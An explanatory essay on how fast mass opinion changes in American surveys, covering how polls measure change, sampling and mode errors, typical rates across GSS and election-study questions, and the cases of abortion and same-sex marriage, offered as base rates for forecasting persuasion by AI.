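# How fast mass public opinion changes on contested issues, and what that implies for persuasion by AI

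## What a rate of opinion change is and how polls measure it

To pollsters, public opinion on an issue is the share of a population that gives a particular answer to a particular question. Gallup, the American polling company, still asks some questions that it first put to national samples in the 1930s, and long series like these show how quickly opinion changes across a whole country. They have recently come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because AI systems can hold persuasive conversations with very large numbers of people. Anyone forecasting how far such systems could shift a country's views needs to know roughly how fast those views have shifted before. Forecasters call a starting estimate taken from comparable past cases a *base rate*.

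The *rate of change* of an opinion is the change in the share of people who hold it, divided by the time the change took. Its unit is the percentage point per year. A move from 40% to 45% is five percentage points. (It is also a 12.5% increase in the number of supporters, which is why it causes trouble when writers put "percent" for "points".)

### How a thousand people stand in for a country

Pollsters can't interview every adult, so they interview a sample. PBS's *How to read the polls in 2020* makes the usual comparison with soup, where one spoonful is enough to tell how the pot tastes. That works only if the soup has been stirred, and pollsters get the same effect by selecting people at random. If a computer dials telephone numbers at random, supporters and opponents of a policy should appear in the sample in roughly the same proportions as in the country. The size of the population hardly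 matters, so a sample of a thousand people works about as well for the United States as for Denmark.

Some groups answer polls more readily than others, and pollsters correct for this by *weighting*. If graduates make up half of the sample but a third of the population, each graduate's answer counts for less.

Even a well-weighted poll can be inaccurate, because the wording of a question or the way it is asked can bias the answers. This matters less for measuring change, as long as the bias stays the same. Suppose a question's wording inflates support by five points in both 1996 and 2026. The poll will overstate support in each year but still measure the change between them correctly. If the pollster rewords the question in between and removes the bias, the measured change will be off by five points, and that error will look like a change in opinion. As Smith wrote in *Is There Real Opinion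 Change?* (1994), "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." Smith directed the General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC has run in the United States since 1972 and which supplies much of the evidence on slow-moving opinions.

### Net and gross change

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and 500 say yes. A year later, 100 people have switched from yes to no and another 100 from no to yes, so 500 still say yes. The *net change* is zero, but the *gross change*, which counts everyone who switched in either direction, is 200 people, a fifth of the group.

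Most long series come from *repeated cross-sections*, surveys that put the same question to a new sample each time. These show the net change in opinion but not how many individuals switched in each direction. To measure that, researchers need a *panel*, which questions the same people repeatedly. Pew Research Center's *Voters rarely switch parties but recent shifts further educational racial divergence* (2020) used a panel of 11,077 American registered voters, who were interviewed five times between September 2018 and July 2020, a period that included an impeachment and the start of a pandemic. By the end, 4% of the voters had moved from the Republican side to the Democratic side and 5% had moved the other way, so the balance between the parties barely changed. About one in five had changed their answer at some point, including people who later changed it back. Some of these changes presumably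 reflect careless answering.

Cross-sectional polls can at least show groups moving apart. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) reports that national support for same-sex marriage stayed between 68% and 71% from 2021 to 2025, while Republican support fell from 55% to 41% and Democratic support rose to 88%.

The net rate of opinion change can be near zero even when many people are open to persuasion, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. It measures how far overall opinion moved under whatever mix of pressures was acting on it.

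### Three ways to state a rate

The simplest way to measure a rate of opinion change is to divide the difference between the first and last poll results by the years between them. Rosenfeld (2017) reports in *Moving a Mountain* that the share of Americans in the General Social Survey who thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. That is 47.6 percentage points in 28 years, or 1.7 points a year. Because this method uses only two surveys, an unlucky sample in either one can skew the result.

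A fitted line is the straight line that comes closest to all the readings, and its slope is the rate. Rosenfeld's slope for the same question is 1.76 points a year, close to the endpoint figure because support rose fairly steadily. Both figures depend on how the analyst counts neutral answers. Rosenfeld grouped "neither agree nor disagree" with disapproval; leaving those answers out would have made the change look faster.

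The remaining method deals with an oddity of percentages. A move from 2% to 6% and a move from 50% to 54% are both four points, but in the first case the number of supporters triples and in the second it grows by a twelfth. Statisticians often prefer a scale on which those moves differ. For a share *p*, the *odds* are *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the *log odds* are the natural logarithm of that:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

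A rise in support from 2% to 6% adds 1.14 on the log-odds scale, while a rise from 50% to 54% adds 0.16, about a seventh as much. The scale suits opinions that begin with a small minority and spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again when few opponents remain. If the log-odds slope *b* is constant and *p* is the share of people in support, the speed in points per year is 100 × *b* × *p* × (1 − *p*). Rosenfeld estimated a slope of 0.066 a year for same-sex marriage, using the full range of five answers. At that slope, support grows by about 1.65 points a year when it stands at 50%, but by only 0.3 when it stands at 5%. Slow early growth in points is therefore poor evidence that support will keep growing slowly.

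The log-odds scale misleads at the extremes, though. Rosenfeld gives the example of an opinion that goes from 0.1% to 1% support. Hardly anyone has changed their mind, but the log odds rise by 2.3, nearly as much as they did for support for same-sex marriage from 1988 to 2016 (2.4).

All of these methods measure *sustained* rates, meaning movement in one direction over the whole period. A *peak* rate is the fastest movement within some shorter stretch, and it can be many times higher. The share of Americans who called sex between two adults of the same sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993, or 5.7 points a year, whereas the six gay-rights questions in the General Social Survey moved by an average of one point a year over their full runs. Reversals widen the gap between the two rates. Rosenfeld cites Gallup figures in which the share of Americans naming civil rights or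 racial problems as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50% during 1963. By 1965 it had fallen below 20%, so polls taken only at the beginning and end of that period would have missed most of the movement.

Peak rates also tend to overstate change, because the steepest year in a long series is often one in which chance exaggerated the movement. In an example from Smith, approval of suicide for people with an incurable disease rose from 49.0% in 1989 to 59.5% in 1990, but his fitted long-term trend gave 54.2% and 56.4% for those years. On that reading, the first sample came out low and the second high, and most of the apparent rise was due to chance.

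### How large a change must be before two polls can show it

Chance error of this sort has a known size. Toss a fair coin 1,000 times and you will seldom get exactly 500 heads. A random sample of 1,000 from an evenly divided public behaves in the same way, and the typical miss, the *standard error*, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 percentage points. In 95 samples out of 100 the result lands within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. That gives the familiar *margin of error* of about three points either way.

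The difference between two polls includes the chance error of both. For a question that splits the public about evenly, a simple random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.58 points. The errors of two such polls are independent, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.58² + 1.58²) ≈ 2.24 points. The polls must therefore differ by about 4.4 points (1.96 × 2.24) before an analyst can tell the change from chance at the usual 95% standard. Polls taken further apart can detect slower change, because the same 4.4 points is spread over more years.

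| People in each poll | Smallest detectable change (points) | As a yearly rate, polls 1 year apart | 5 years apart | 10 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A change must be larger than these thresholds for polls to detect it reliably. A true change of 4.4 points would pass the test only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change must be about 6.3 points. Two ordinary polls a year apart can therefore detect only fast change. Rosenfeld puts the pace of the median question in the General Social Survey at 0.24 points a year, and at that rate opinion would take about 18 years to move 4.4 points. A longer series of polls can help detect slower change. Pew Research Center's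 *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that several polls in a row moving in the same direction can be good evidence of a trend, even when no two consecutive polls differ by enough to pass the test.

In May 2023, Gallup (2023) asked 1,011 adults whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid, and 71% said it should. Three years later, Gallup (2026) put the question to 1,001 adults and got 65%. If both polls were simple random samples, a change would need to exceed about 4.1 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, and the six-point fall is well above that. But weighting makes estimates less stable, which is called the *design effect*. Gallup's stated margin of four points for each poll allows for this, and the two margins combine to √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points, only slightly less than the fall. The fall averages two points a year, with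 a plausible range from about 0.1 to 3.9.

The readings in between were 69% and 68%. No single yearly change means much alone, but all three are declines, and a line through the four polls falls by 1.9 points a year, give or take 1.8. However, 71% was the highest reading in the whole series, so chance may have raised it and exaggerated the fall. Gallup also changed its methods. In January 2024 it handed its telephone interviewing to an outside firm, after trial runs in which most results showed no significant difference. It also now weights by party identification, which is absent from its 2023 list of weights. The new weighting probably didn't cause the fall, because applying the party mix of the 2023 sample to 2026 support within each party gives a total between 63% and 64%, slightly lower than the published figure. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From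 Peak* (2026), most of the change was among Republicans. Support has most likely declined, but these polls leave the speed of the decline very uncertain.

### When the measurement moves and opinion does not

A poll's margin of error covers only error due to chance. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) puts the real average error closer to twice what the stated margin implies. The problem is somewhat smaller for rates of change, because error that stays constant from one poll to the next cancels out, leaving only the error that changes. Smith examined about 2,600 intervals of one or two years in the General Social Survey and found that up to 12 of the 36 largest jumps came wholly or partly from variation in the measurement, even though the survey's staff worked hard to keep everything the same.

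Small differences in wording can shift a poll result as much as decades of ordinary opinion change. Smith found that support for legal homosexual relations between consenting adults was about six points higher when the question added "in their own homes", and 12 to 19.5 points higher with "in the privacy of their own homes". Question order can matter too. Gallup found 33% support for same-sex marriage in March 2004, 42% in May and 32% in July. Only the May poll asked other questions about gay rights first. Gallup now lists polls with and without these lead-in questions separately, although the gap between them is not reliable. A poll without them found 39% support in spring 2005.

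Poll results can also depend on the *mode*, the way the questions reach people. Between 2009 and 2014, just under two-thirds of Americans told Pew's telephone interviewers that gays and lesbians faced a lot of discrimination. In a 2014 web survey, 48% said so. Pew Research Center (2019) could rule out a collapse in opinion because Pew had randomly assigned people to the web survey or a telephone survey, and 62% of those on the telephone still said there was a lot of discrimination. In the same experiment, 63% of Democrats and Democratic leaners expressed a "very unfavorable" view of the Republican politician Sarah Palin on the web, compared with 44% on the telephone (Pew Research Center, 2015). Answers to other questions hardly differ by mode. In a 2017 test, approval of Barack Obama's health care law was 48% in both modes.

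The General Social Survey, long conducted mainly face to face, moved mostly to the web in 2021 and has combined the two modes since 2022. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* lists the question about a relative marrying a Black person among those likely to be affected by interview mode, and the same-sex marriage question among those less likely to be. NORC's *What's New in 2022* treats neither mode as the correct one. NORC's *What's New in 2024* advises researchers to warn readers that changes in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may be real or may come from the new methods.

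Much of the difference between modes comes from *social desirability*, people's reluctance to admit an unpopular view to another person. A constant reluctance would cancel out when measuring change, like any other constant error, but it may fade or shift to the other side as the opinion gains ground. Suppose true support for something rises from 30% to 40%, and one supporter in five hides it at the start while nobody does at the end. The polls will go from 24% to 40%, so a ten-point change will look like sixteen. Polls will also exaggerate the change if opponents start to keep quiet as they become the minority. If supporters grow more afraid to speak, a real rise may not show at all. It is hard to say how often this happens, and it is easy to overuse as an explanation. According to Pew, several tests for "shy" supporters of Donald Trump found little or no sign of them.

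Polls can also show a swing in opinion when the mix of people answering them changes. After Barack Obama's weak first debate against Mitt Romney in October 2012, polls showed Obama's support dropping sharply. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Rothschild, Goel and colleagues, 2014) used a large panel on the Xbox gaming platform that had recorded each person's party before the debate. Adjusting the results only for demographics such as age, sex and race showed Obama losing six points in four days, but adjusting for party as well reduced the loss to two or three. More than half of the apparent swing came from Democrats being less willing to answer polls for a couple of weeks. Because dramatic events can change who responds at the same time as they change minds, the fastest movements in the polling record need the most checking.

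Pollsters cannot hold everything constant when they measure a trend. Gallup has kept its trend surveys on the telephone because its own parallel tests, which began in 2021, showed that moving to the web could shift many of its long-running measures. But *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, reports that nonresponse bias is getting worse and differs between survey modes. A telephone poll that asks the same question every year may therefore be reaching a different part of the public each time.

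## How fast most opinions move

Most opinions move slowly. Rosenfeld estimates that the typical opinion in the long American survey series shifts by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. But the view that public opinion is stable rests largely on an earlier count of how often polls show any change.

### How often polls show a change

*Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) covers 1,128 questions about government policy that pollsters asked Americans more than once, in the same words, between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of these questions, opinion never changed by six points or more, the smallest change Page and Shapiro treated as more than sampling error. The remaining questions produced 556 significant changes, as opinion on some of them changed more than once. Of those changes, 44% were smaller than ten points and 13% were 20 points or more.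 The biggest ones usually took many years.

Page and Shapiro describe the typical change as small, but their figures mean that 56% of the changes, about 310, were at least ten points. If each of these had happened on a different question, just over a quarter of the 1,128 questions would have had one. The true share is probably lower, but large changes were not very rare.

Quick reversals were less common. Page and Shapiro looked for them in 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough for reversals to show. They counted a question as fluctuating if it showed two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or three changes within four years. Only 31 questions (18%) met this definition. Pollsters presumably ask most often about issues in the news, so the figure for policy questions in general may be lower.

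One poll result also predicted the next one well. To study television news, Page and Shapiro had gathered 80 questions that pollsters repeated within weeks or months. The first result accounted for 85% of the variation in the second, which still leaves room for real movement. Suppose support across the 80 questions had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points. The unexplained part of the second result would then have a standard deviation of about eight points, and sampling error would account for only some of it.

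Abrupt changes in opinion are most common on foreign policy. When Smith classified the 36 largest short-term jumps in the General Social Survey (GSS), half of those he could not attribute to measurement concerned foreign affairs or the military. But Shapiro and Page (1988), in *Foreign Policy and the Rational Public*, found that even foreign policy opinions tended to be stable, and that they changed in understandable ways when events did.

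The six-point threshold is open to criticism. According to Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, it suits an evenly split question in polls of about 1,000 people. In polls of 2,000 or more, a change of four or five points can be significant, and when opinion is split 90 to 10, two points can be enough. Once Barabas took each poll's size and split into account, many cases previously classed as stable counted as changes. With this correction, opinion looks less fixed, but it doesn't appear to move much faster, because every added change is smaller than six points.

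A bigger problem is that the count doesn't adjust for the time between polls. Pollsters repeated some of these questions after a few weeks and others after many years. An opinion drifting at a quarter of a point a year would need about 25 years to cross the six-point line, so Page and Shapiro would have classed it as unchanged over almost any shorter interval. Their count is good evidence that opinion doesn't swing wildly, but measuring how fast it moves requires dividing each change by the number of years between polls.

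### Rates for 670 survey questions

Rosenfeld did this for two large sets of questions, one from the GSS between 1972 and 2016 and the other from the American National Election Studies, a series of voter surveys, between 1952 and 2012. He kept every attitude question asked at least three times over at least ten years, which gave him 483 from the GSS and 187 from the election studies. He left out questions about people's demographic characteristics, behaviour, health, experiences and current jobs, along with opinions about candidates in a single election. For each question he fitted a line to the share who approved and took its slope, ignoring whether it rose or fell.

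The table shows his results and how long a ten-point change would take at each rate. At the 95th percentile, opinion moved faster than it did on 95 per cent of the questions.

| | GSS (points a year) | Years to move 10 points | Election studies (points a year) | Years to move 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.24 | 42 | 0.27 | 37 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 29 | 0.43 | 23 |
| 75th percentile | 0.50 | 20 | 0.58 | 17 |
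| 90th percentile | 0.79 | 13 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 95th percentile | 0.97 | 10 | 1.43 | 7.0 |
| 99th percentile | 1.53 | 6.5 | 1.76 | 5.7 |

Opinion moved fast enough to change by ten points in a decade on one question in 20 in the GSS and one in ten in the election studies. Support for same-sex marriage, the outlier in the GSS, rose by 1.76 points a year, or ten points in under six years.

The waiting times are calculated as if an opinion kept moving in one direction at a constant rate, and few opinions do that for 42 years. The average GSS series in Rosenfeld's set covers only 25 years, and the median question ended 5.4 points from where it started. Many of these opinions may never move ten points.

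The election-study rates are higher partly because the wording of those questions was less consistent. In 2008, for example, interviewers gave the answer choices for a question about trust in the media in reverse order. Another question asked about "the women's liberation movement" until 1984 and "the women's movement" from 1986. Both questions are among the fast movers. The GSS figures are therefore probably the better guide.

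In the GSS, opinion moved at about the same pace on every subject except gay rights. The averages for race, religion, government, abortion and everything else all fell between 0.30 and 0.35 points a year. In the election studies, opinion on government moved faster, at 0.64 points a year.

Some of the slowest movement is only noise. Rosenfeld ignored the direction of each slope, so upward and downward chance errors could not cancel out. If an evenly split public never changed its mind, a line fitted to three polls of 1,500 people spread evenly over ten years would still slope up or down by about 0.15 points a year on average. With 15 polls over 25 years, the figure drops to about 0.03, so the noise matters mainly for questions that pollsters asked only a few times.

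Smith's averages look much faster than Rosenfeld's, mostly because they include different questions. In a set of 137 GSS trends covering about 15 years each, linear change averaged 1.1 points a year. In a larger set of 455 trends on liberal and conservative issues from 1936 to 1985, the linear trends averaged 1.3. The 1.1 average covers only the 41% of the 137 questions that had a detectable linear movement. If the other 59% had not moved at all, the average for the whole set would have been about 0.45, which is not far from Rosenfeld's mean of 0.34. A forecaster who knows nothing about an opinion should start from a quarter to a third of a point a year. If the opinion has already been moving steadily for a decade or more, one point a year is more reasonable.

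Later work on the GSS fits the same pattern. In *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, Hout (2020) examined 276 items, including some on behaviour, and measured how much of the variation in answers was associated with the year of the survey or the respondent's year of birth. For general happiness, belief in life after death and whether people get ahead by luck or hard work, more than 99% of the variation was among people of the same generation answering in the same year. Marsden, Smith and Hout (2020) reviewed the survey's first half-century in *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century* and judged most social change to be "gradual rather than abrupt". The survey's later move to the web makes it harder to extend the rates past 2018.

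### Abortion as an example of stability

Americans' views on abortion have changed little overall in half a century. In the GSS, the share saying that a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion fell from 48.9% in 1972 to 43.9% in 2016, or 0.11 points a year. Gallup asks whether abortion should be legal in any circumstances, only in some, or in none. The share answering "any" rose from 21% in April 1975 to 33% in May 2026, or 0.24 points a year, the same as Rosenfeld's median. The share answering "none" fell from 22% to 17%.

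Support for legal abortion under any circumstances fluctuated between those endpoints. It rose from 24% in the autumn of 1988 to 33% in September 1991, then fell to 21% by July 2009, the same level as in 1975. It later rose from 25% in 2019 to 35% in 2022, or 3.3 points a year, about 14 times the long-run rate. The 2019 reading was probably a little low by chance, since Gallup found 29% in both 2018 and 2020. Measured from 2018, the rate is 1.5 points a year.

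In June 2022 the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right. A draft of the decision had leaked in May. Pollsters have since disagreed about whether the episode changed opinion for good:

- Writing for Gallup, Hogenboom-Jones (2026), in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, concludes that the shift has held. In May 2026, 48% wanted abortion to be legal in all or most circumstances, whereas for most of the quarter century before 2022 clear majorities had preferred tighter limits.
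- Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal in All* (2026) describes a return to the level before the ruling. Support for legal abortion in all or most cases was 61% in March 2022, 63% in 2024 and 60% in January 2026.
- The polling partnership of the Associated Press and NORC found a larger rise and fall. The Vindicator's *Most Americans support legal abortions new poll concludes* (2025) gives its figures for the same position as 57% in June 2021, 65% in May 2022, 70% in June 2024 and 64% in 2025.

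Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Gallup's figure for "all or most" was 38% in 2019, 45% in 2021, 53% just after the draft leaked and 48% in 2026. The 2026 figure is ten points above 2019 but only three above 2021, which is within the margin of error. Most of the lasting rise therefore came before the leak. The AP-NORC polls show more clearly how a fast change can fade. *Support for legal abortion increased since Roe v. Wade was overturned* (2024) reported that the share wanting their state to allow abortion for any reason had risen from 49% in 2021 to 61% in 2024. A year later it was back to about half.

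Support for legal abortion had jumped after a court ruling once before. Smith notes that it rose by 6.0 to 8.4 points on six GSS questions from 1972 to 1973, and only among the 85% of people who had heard about *Roe*. A comparison of 1972 with 2016 shows neither that jump nor the widening gap between the parties. Pew puts the difference between Democrats and Republicans at 24 points in 2007 and 48 in 2026, while the national total has moved far less.

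So even a typical, slow-moving opinion can shift by ten points in a few years. What it has seldom done is keep going.

### Which questions get repeated

Pollsters asked most questions only once, so nobody can calculate a rate of change for them. The 1,128 questions in Page and Shapiro's count were about a fifth of the policy questions they had collected. According to Hout, between 20% and 33% of the questions in each GSS survey appear only that year, and some of the permanent questions have been replaced. If the repeated questions differ from the rest, rates based on them will be wrong for opinion in general.

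The questions that surveys repeat are probably more likely to concern opinions that change slowly. Marsden and colleagues recount that James Davis, who founded the GSS, wanted to begin with questions from earlier national surveys so that researchers could see trends immediately. That meant subjects such as race relations, happiness and trust, which were sure to matter for decades. Questions about a particular bill or crisis become irrelevant once it is resolved. Rosenfeld required three readings over ten years, which excludes many of these questions, and he acknowledges that this removes some fast-changing opinions.

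Opinion on the Vietnam War changed quickly. In 1964, 22.5% of Americans said in the election studies that the country should have stayed out of the war. By 1972, 56.9% did. That is 4.3 points a year for eight years, more than twice the rate for same-sex marriage. Rosenfeld sets such cases aside because the war itself changed. Many people may have kept the same standard for judging the war and changed their answer because it was going worse.

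Excluding Vietnam is right for measuring how quickly people change their minds about a subject that has not itself changed. But a forecast of how quickly a government could lose support for a policy should include it, and for that purpose the published percentiles are too low.

Selection can also make opinion look faster-moving than it is. Hout argues that in an efficient survey every question should show change over time, reveal large differences between people or help to predict one of these. By that standard, a question on which nearly everyone has agreed for 40 years is a candidate for removal, and removing it would take out one of the slowest-moving questions. Many of the permanent GSS questions also began in special modules, some of them on new subjects, where opinion may still have been forming. The two biases partly offset each other, but there is no way to measure either from the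 questions that remain, so it is safest to treat the percentiles as a description of long-running survey questions only.

Average rates over a whole series also hide decades of fast change. Support for legalising marijuana fell during the 1980s, which lowers its average rate, but Hout reports that it rose from 36% in 2006 to 65% in 2018, or 2.4 points a year.

Both sets of rates also cover only the United States. Since 1985 the GSS has shared some questions with similar surveys abroad through the International Social Survey Program, so researchers can make the same calculation for other countries. Until they do, the American percentiles are weak evidence about how fast opinion moves elsewhere.

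Finally, neither count covers the ups and downs of political popularity. Page and Shapiro limited their claim to policies, and Rosenfeld dropped questions about candidates in a single election. Smith reports that a president's approval can swing by 12 to 16 points between polls a week or two apart. During the Watergate scandal, Richard Nixon's approval fell from 67% in January 1973 to 25% in early 1974.

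## Same-sex marriage, the fastest long-run change in American surveys

Support for same-sex marriage in the GSS rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, about seven times as fast as the median opinion in the survey. Gallup found that 27% thought the law should recognise such marriages in 1996, when its series began, and 71% in 2022 and 2023. Gallup's question offers no neutral answer, but support rose by about 1.7 points a year in both series, measured from the first reading to the highest.

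Support rose unevenly. Flores (2013), in *Contextualizing Change in Public Opinion*, averaged national polls from 1992 onwards and found no reliable trend before about 2000. Gallup measured support at 42% in 2004 and 40% in 2009, then 67% in 2018, a rise of three points a year from 2009. The steepest increase was from 40% in May 2009 to 53% in May 2011, or 6.5 points a year, but the next poll, in December 2011, found only 48%, so the May 2011 figure was probably a little high by chance. Three points a year is the more useful estimate of how fast opinion on a moral question can change over a sustained period.

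### The turn in the early 1990s

Views of gay sex began to change well before views of same-sex marriage did. The share of GSS respondents calling sex between two adults of the same sex "always wrong" rose from 74% in 1980 to 77.4% in 1991, then fell to 66.1% in 1993. That drop is the fastest change in the GSS record on gay rights. It is too large to be explained by sampling error, and disapproval kept falling afterwards. Downey, in *Sexual morality*, combines the "always" and "almost always" wrong answers and finds a fall of almost 50 points in the 30 years after 1990, which is close to the average pace of the marriage series.

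Opinions on gay sex and same-sex marriage are closely tied. In 2006, according to Rosenfeld, 13% of people who thought gay sex was always wrong wanted same-sex marriage to be legal, compared with 84% of those who saw nothing wrong with it. Moral disapproval may therefore have had to weaken before support for same-sex marriage could grow, though that support barely changed in polls for years after 1993. A full explanation has to account for both the change in trend in the early 1990s and the rapid rise after 2009, and most proposed causes fit one better than the other.

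### Personal contact

One explanation is that heterosexual Americans learned that people they already knew were gay. In *Newsweek* polls, the share with a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% in 2008. This kind of contact seems to reduce prejudice more than contact between racial groups, because people often form a view of someone before they learn that the person is gay. Rosenfeld adjusted for age, party, region, education and other characteristics, and estimated that having a gay friend would raise a person's chance of supporting same-sex marriage from 35% to 53%.

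Some of that difference probably arises because gay people are more likely to come out to friends they expect to be supportive. Even if contact caused all of it, most of the change in national support would remain unexplained. The share of people with a gay friend grew by 44 points. If each person who gained a gay friend became 18 points more likely to support same-sex marriage, national support would have risen by about eight points, but it rose by about 27 between 1988 and 2008. (This calculation ignores indirect effects, such as someone with a gay friend arguing with their parents.) Half of Americans had a gay friend by about 1995, but support for same-sex marriage didn't reach half until about 2012. Rosenfeld takes this delay to mean that contact works slowly, but it could equally mean that contact wasn't enough.

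Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo (2019), in *Coming Out in America*, tested the idea by comparing states. They argue that the AIDS epidemic pushed gay men to come out and organise, so people in states with more cases would have had more exposure to gay people. They compared how approval of same-sex relationships changed in each state before the epidemic, during it but before the 1992 presidential election, and after the election. Approval rose more in states with higher AIDS rates, but only after the election. They estimate that views in low-AIDS states would have changed 50% more between the 1970s and the 1990s if those states had had the AIDS rate of a high-AIDS state.

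The whole effect came from women, and the study could not establish why. Approval among women in low-AIDS states rose from 16.1% to 20.1%, and the model implies that it would have reached 28% with the higher exposure. AIDS rates are also correlated with other things, such as the size of a state's gay population and how open its communities are, so the result is better evidence for exposure in general than for friendship in particular. The journal version of the study, by Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo (2025), measures exposure to the gay population in several ways and again finds that approval rose more where exposure was greater.

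### Clinton's 1992 campaign

Contact with gay people can't easily explain why opinion turned so sharply around 1992. Bill Clinton's first presidential campaign fits the timing. Clinton promised to end the ban on gay people in the military, and in his televised speech accepting the Democratic nomination he named them among the groups that politicians had treated as outsiders. Until then, Rosenfeld argues, political leaders who mentioned gay people had been hostile, and most heterosexual Americans had little else to base their views on. The GSS shows the generations then aged about 20, 40 and 60 all becoming more tolerant at around the same time, as one would expect from a national event.

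But this is one coincidence in time, and other things were happening too. All five leading Democratic contenders in 1992 wanted to lift the ban, so Clinton was not the only leader whose message could have mattered. If voters had been following their party's candidate, Democrats should also have pulled away from Republicans. Fernández and Parsa (2021), in *Gay Politics Goes Mainstream*, found that the gap between the parties had already opened in the mid-1980s and that the debates of 1992 and 1993 did not widen it. That fits better with the idea that the long public argument over gay soldiers made people in both parties think about a subject they had mostly ignored.

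As president, Clinton signed "don't ask, don't tell", which let gay people serve in the military only if they kept their sexuality secret. He then signed the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996, which blocked federal recognition of same-sex marriages. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls still rose from 27% in 1996 to 35% in 1999. Even if the campaign helped start the change, it continued without much help from the White House.

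### Framing, courts and money

Campaigners for same-sex marriage learned to talk about love and commitment, while opponents described homosexuality as a sickness or a threat to the family. Rosenfeld's evidence that the friendlier framing worked comes from Massachusetts, where the state's highest court ordered legalisation in 2003. Opponents tried to overturn the ruling by amending the state constitution. Supporters introduced legislators to married same-sex couples from their own districts, some of whom were the first openly gay people the legislators had talked to, and the amendment failed. This evidence concerns a few legislators and doesn't measure any effect on the public. Rosenfeld also concedes that framing can be used to explain any win after the fact.

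The effect of court rulings is easier to check because each ruling has a known date. In June 2015 the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Gallup found 60% support the month before, 58% the month after and 61% the following May. Support had been rising by more than three points a year since 2009, so if anything the rise paused around the time of the ruling.

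Earlier rulings may have set support back. When Gallup asked about marriage without first asking other questions on gay rights, support was 39% just after the Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex in June 2003, 35% in October and 31% in December, a month after the Massachusetts decision. But polls of this kind are noisy. In spring 2005, support was 28% and 39% in two of them taken about six weeks apart.

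Studies disagree about how legalisation affects public opinion. Fernández and colleagues cite a study by Adams and Waddell that used differences in when American states legalised same-sex marriage. It found that legalisation was associated with more polarised opinion and no overall gain in support. In Europe, a study by Aksoy and others found that attitudes improved after governments recognised same-sex relationships. The results may differ because courts imposed many of the American laws, but neither study establishes this.

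Flores suggests looking at referendums instead. By 2008 supporters of same-sex marriage had lost nearly three dozen state votes in a row, and each campaign had made people in that state think about an issue they might otherwise have ignored. Maine's voters rejected same-sex marriage in 2009 and approved it in 2012. Flores found that opinion changed at quite different speeds in different states, which is evidence against a single national shift in culture. Flores did not settle how much the referendums contributed.

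Money is the easiest explanation to reject, because for two decades opinion moved towards the side with less of it. In the early 1990s the main national groups opposing gay rights had more than ten times the revenue of the main groups supporting them, and in 2010 the supporters still took in barely a third as much. Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian organisation, averaged more than $150 million a year between 1990 and 2010 (in 2015 dollars). The five largest gay-rights groups together did not reach $50 million a year until 2008. Not all of Focus on the Family's money went towards opposing gay rights, but the totals also leave out the Catholic Church and the Republican Party, both of which opposed same-sex marriage. The opponents' money may have slowed the change, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

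### A panel that followed the same people

Most of this evidence compares different people or matches national trends by date. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) provides stronger evidence because it used a panel of 1,378 American adults who answered the same question in November 2008, October 2014 and February 2016. They could choose full marriage rights, civil unions or no legal recognition. The share choosing full marriage rights rose by 13 points. Between one wave and the next, 16% to 29% of the panel changed their answer, with a fair number moving in each direction.

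The analysis compares each person only with the same person in an earlier wave, so fixed traits such as upbringing or temperament cancel out. That includes any fixed trait that makes some people both more tolerant and more likely to have gay friends. A separate term for each wave removes any shift that affected the whole panel equally. The remaining estimate shows whether people whose lives changed in a particular way changed their views more than everyone else did.

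Three kinds of change mattered by this test. The table shows the model's estimates for fairly large changes in a person's life, along with how common changes of each kind were, whatever their size.

| Change in a person's life | Chance of supporting full marriage rights | How many people changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of a gay friend or relative | Up by over 20 points | 17% of the panel |
| Going from religious services more than once a week to never | From 18.9% to 53.3% | 28% went less often, mostly by smaller steps |
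| Going from no high-school diploma to a bachelor's degree | From 21.8% to 46.3% | About 10% gained some education, usually less |

No longer identifying as a born-again Christian also more than doubled a person's chance of supporting same-sex marriage. But few people changed as much as the table's examples, and some moved in the opposite direction. The share with gay friends or relatives, for instance, rose only from 64.0% to 71.3%. After accounting for this, Lee and Mutz found that contact, religion and education together explained about four of the 13 points, with contact explaining the most.

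The other nine points remain unexplained. Lee and Mutz checked whether Democrats or African Americans had moved more than others, as they might have if Barack Obama's support for same-sex marriage had persuaded them. They also looked for extra movement among Catholics, in case Pope Francis's softer tone had an effect, and among people in states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage. None of these groups had moved more than others. Republicans moved more than Democrats, who had started out more supportive, and the change was about the same across age, sex, race, income and region.

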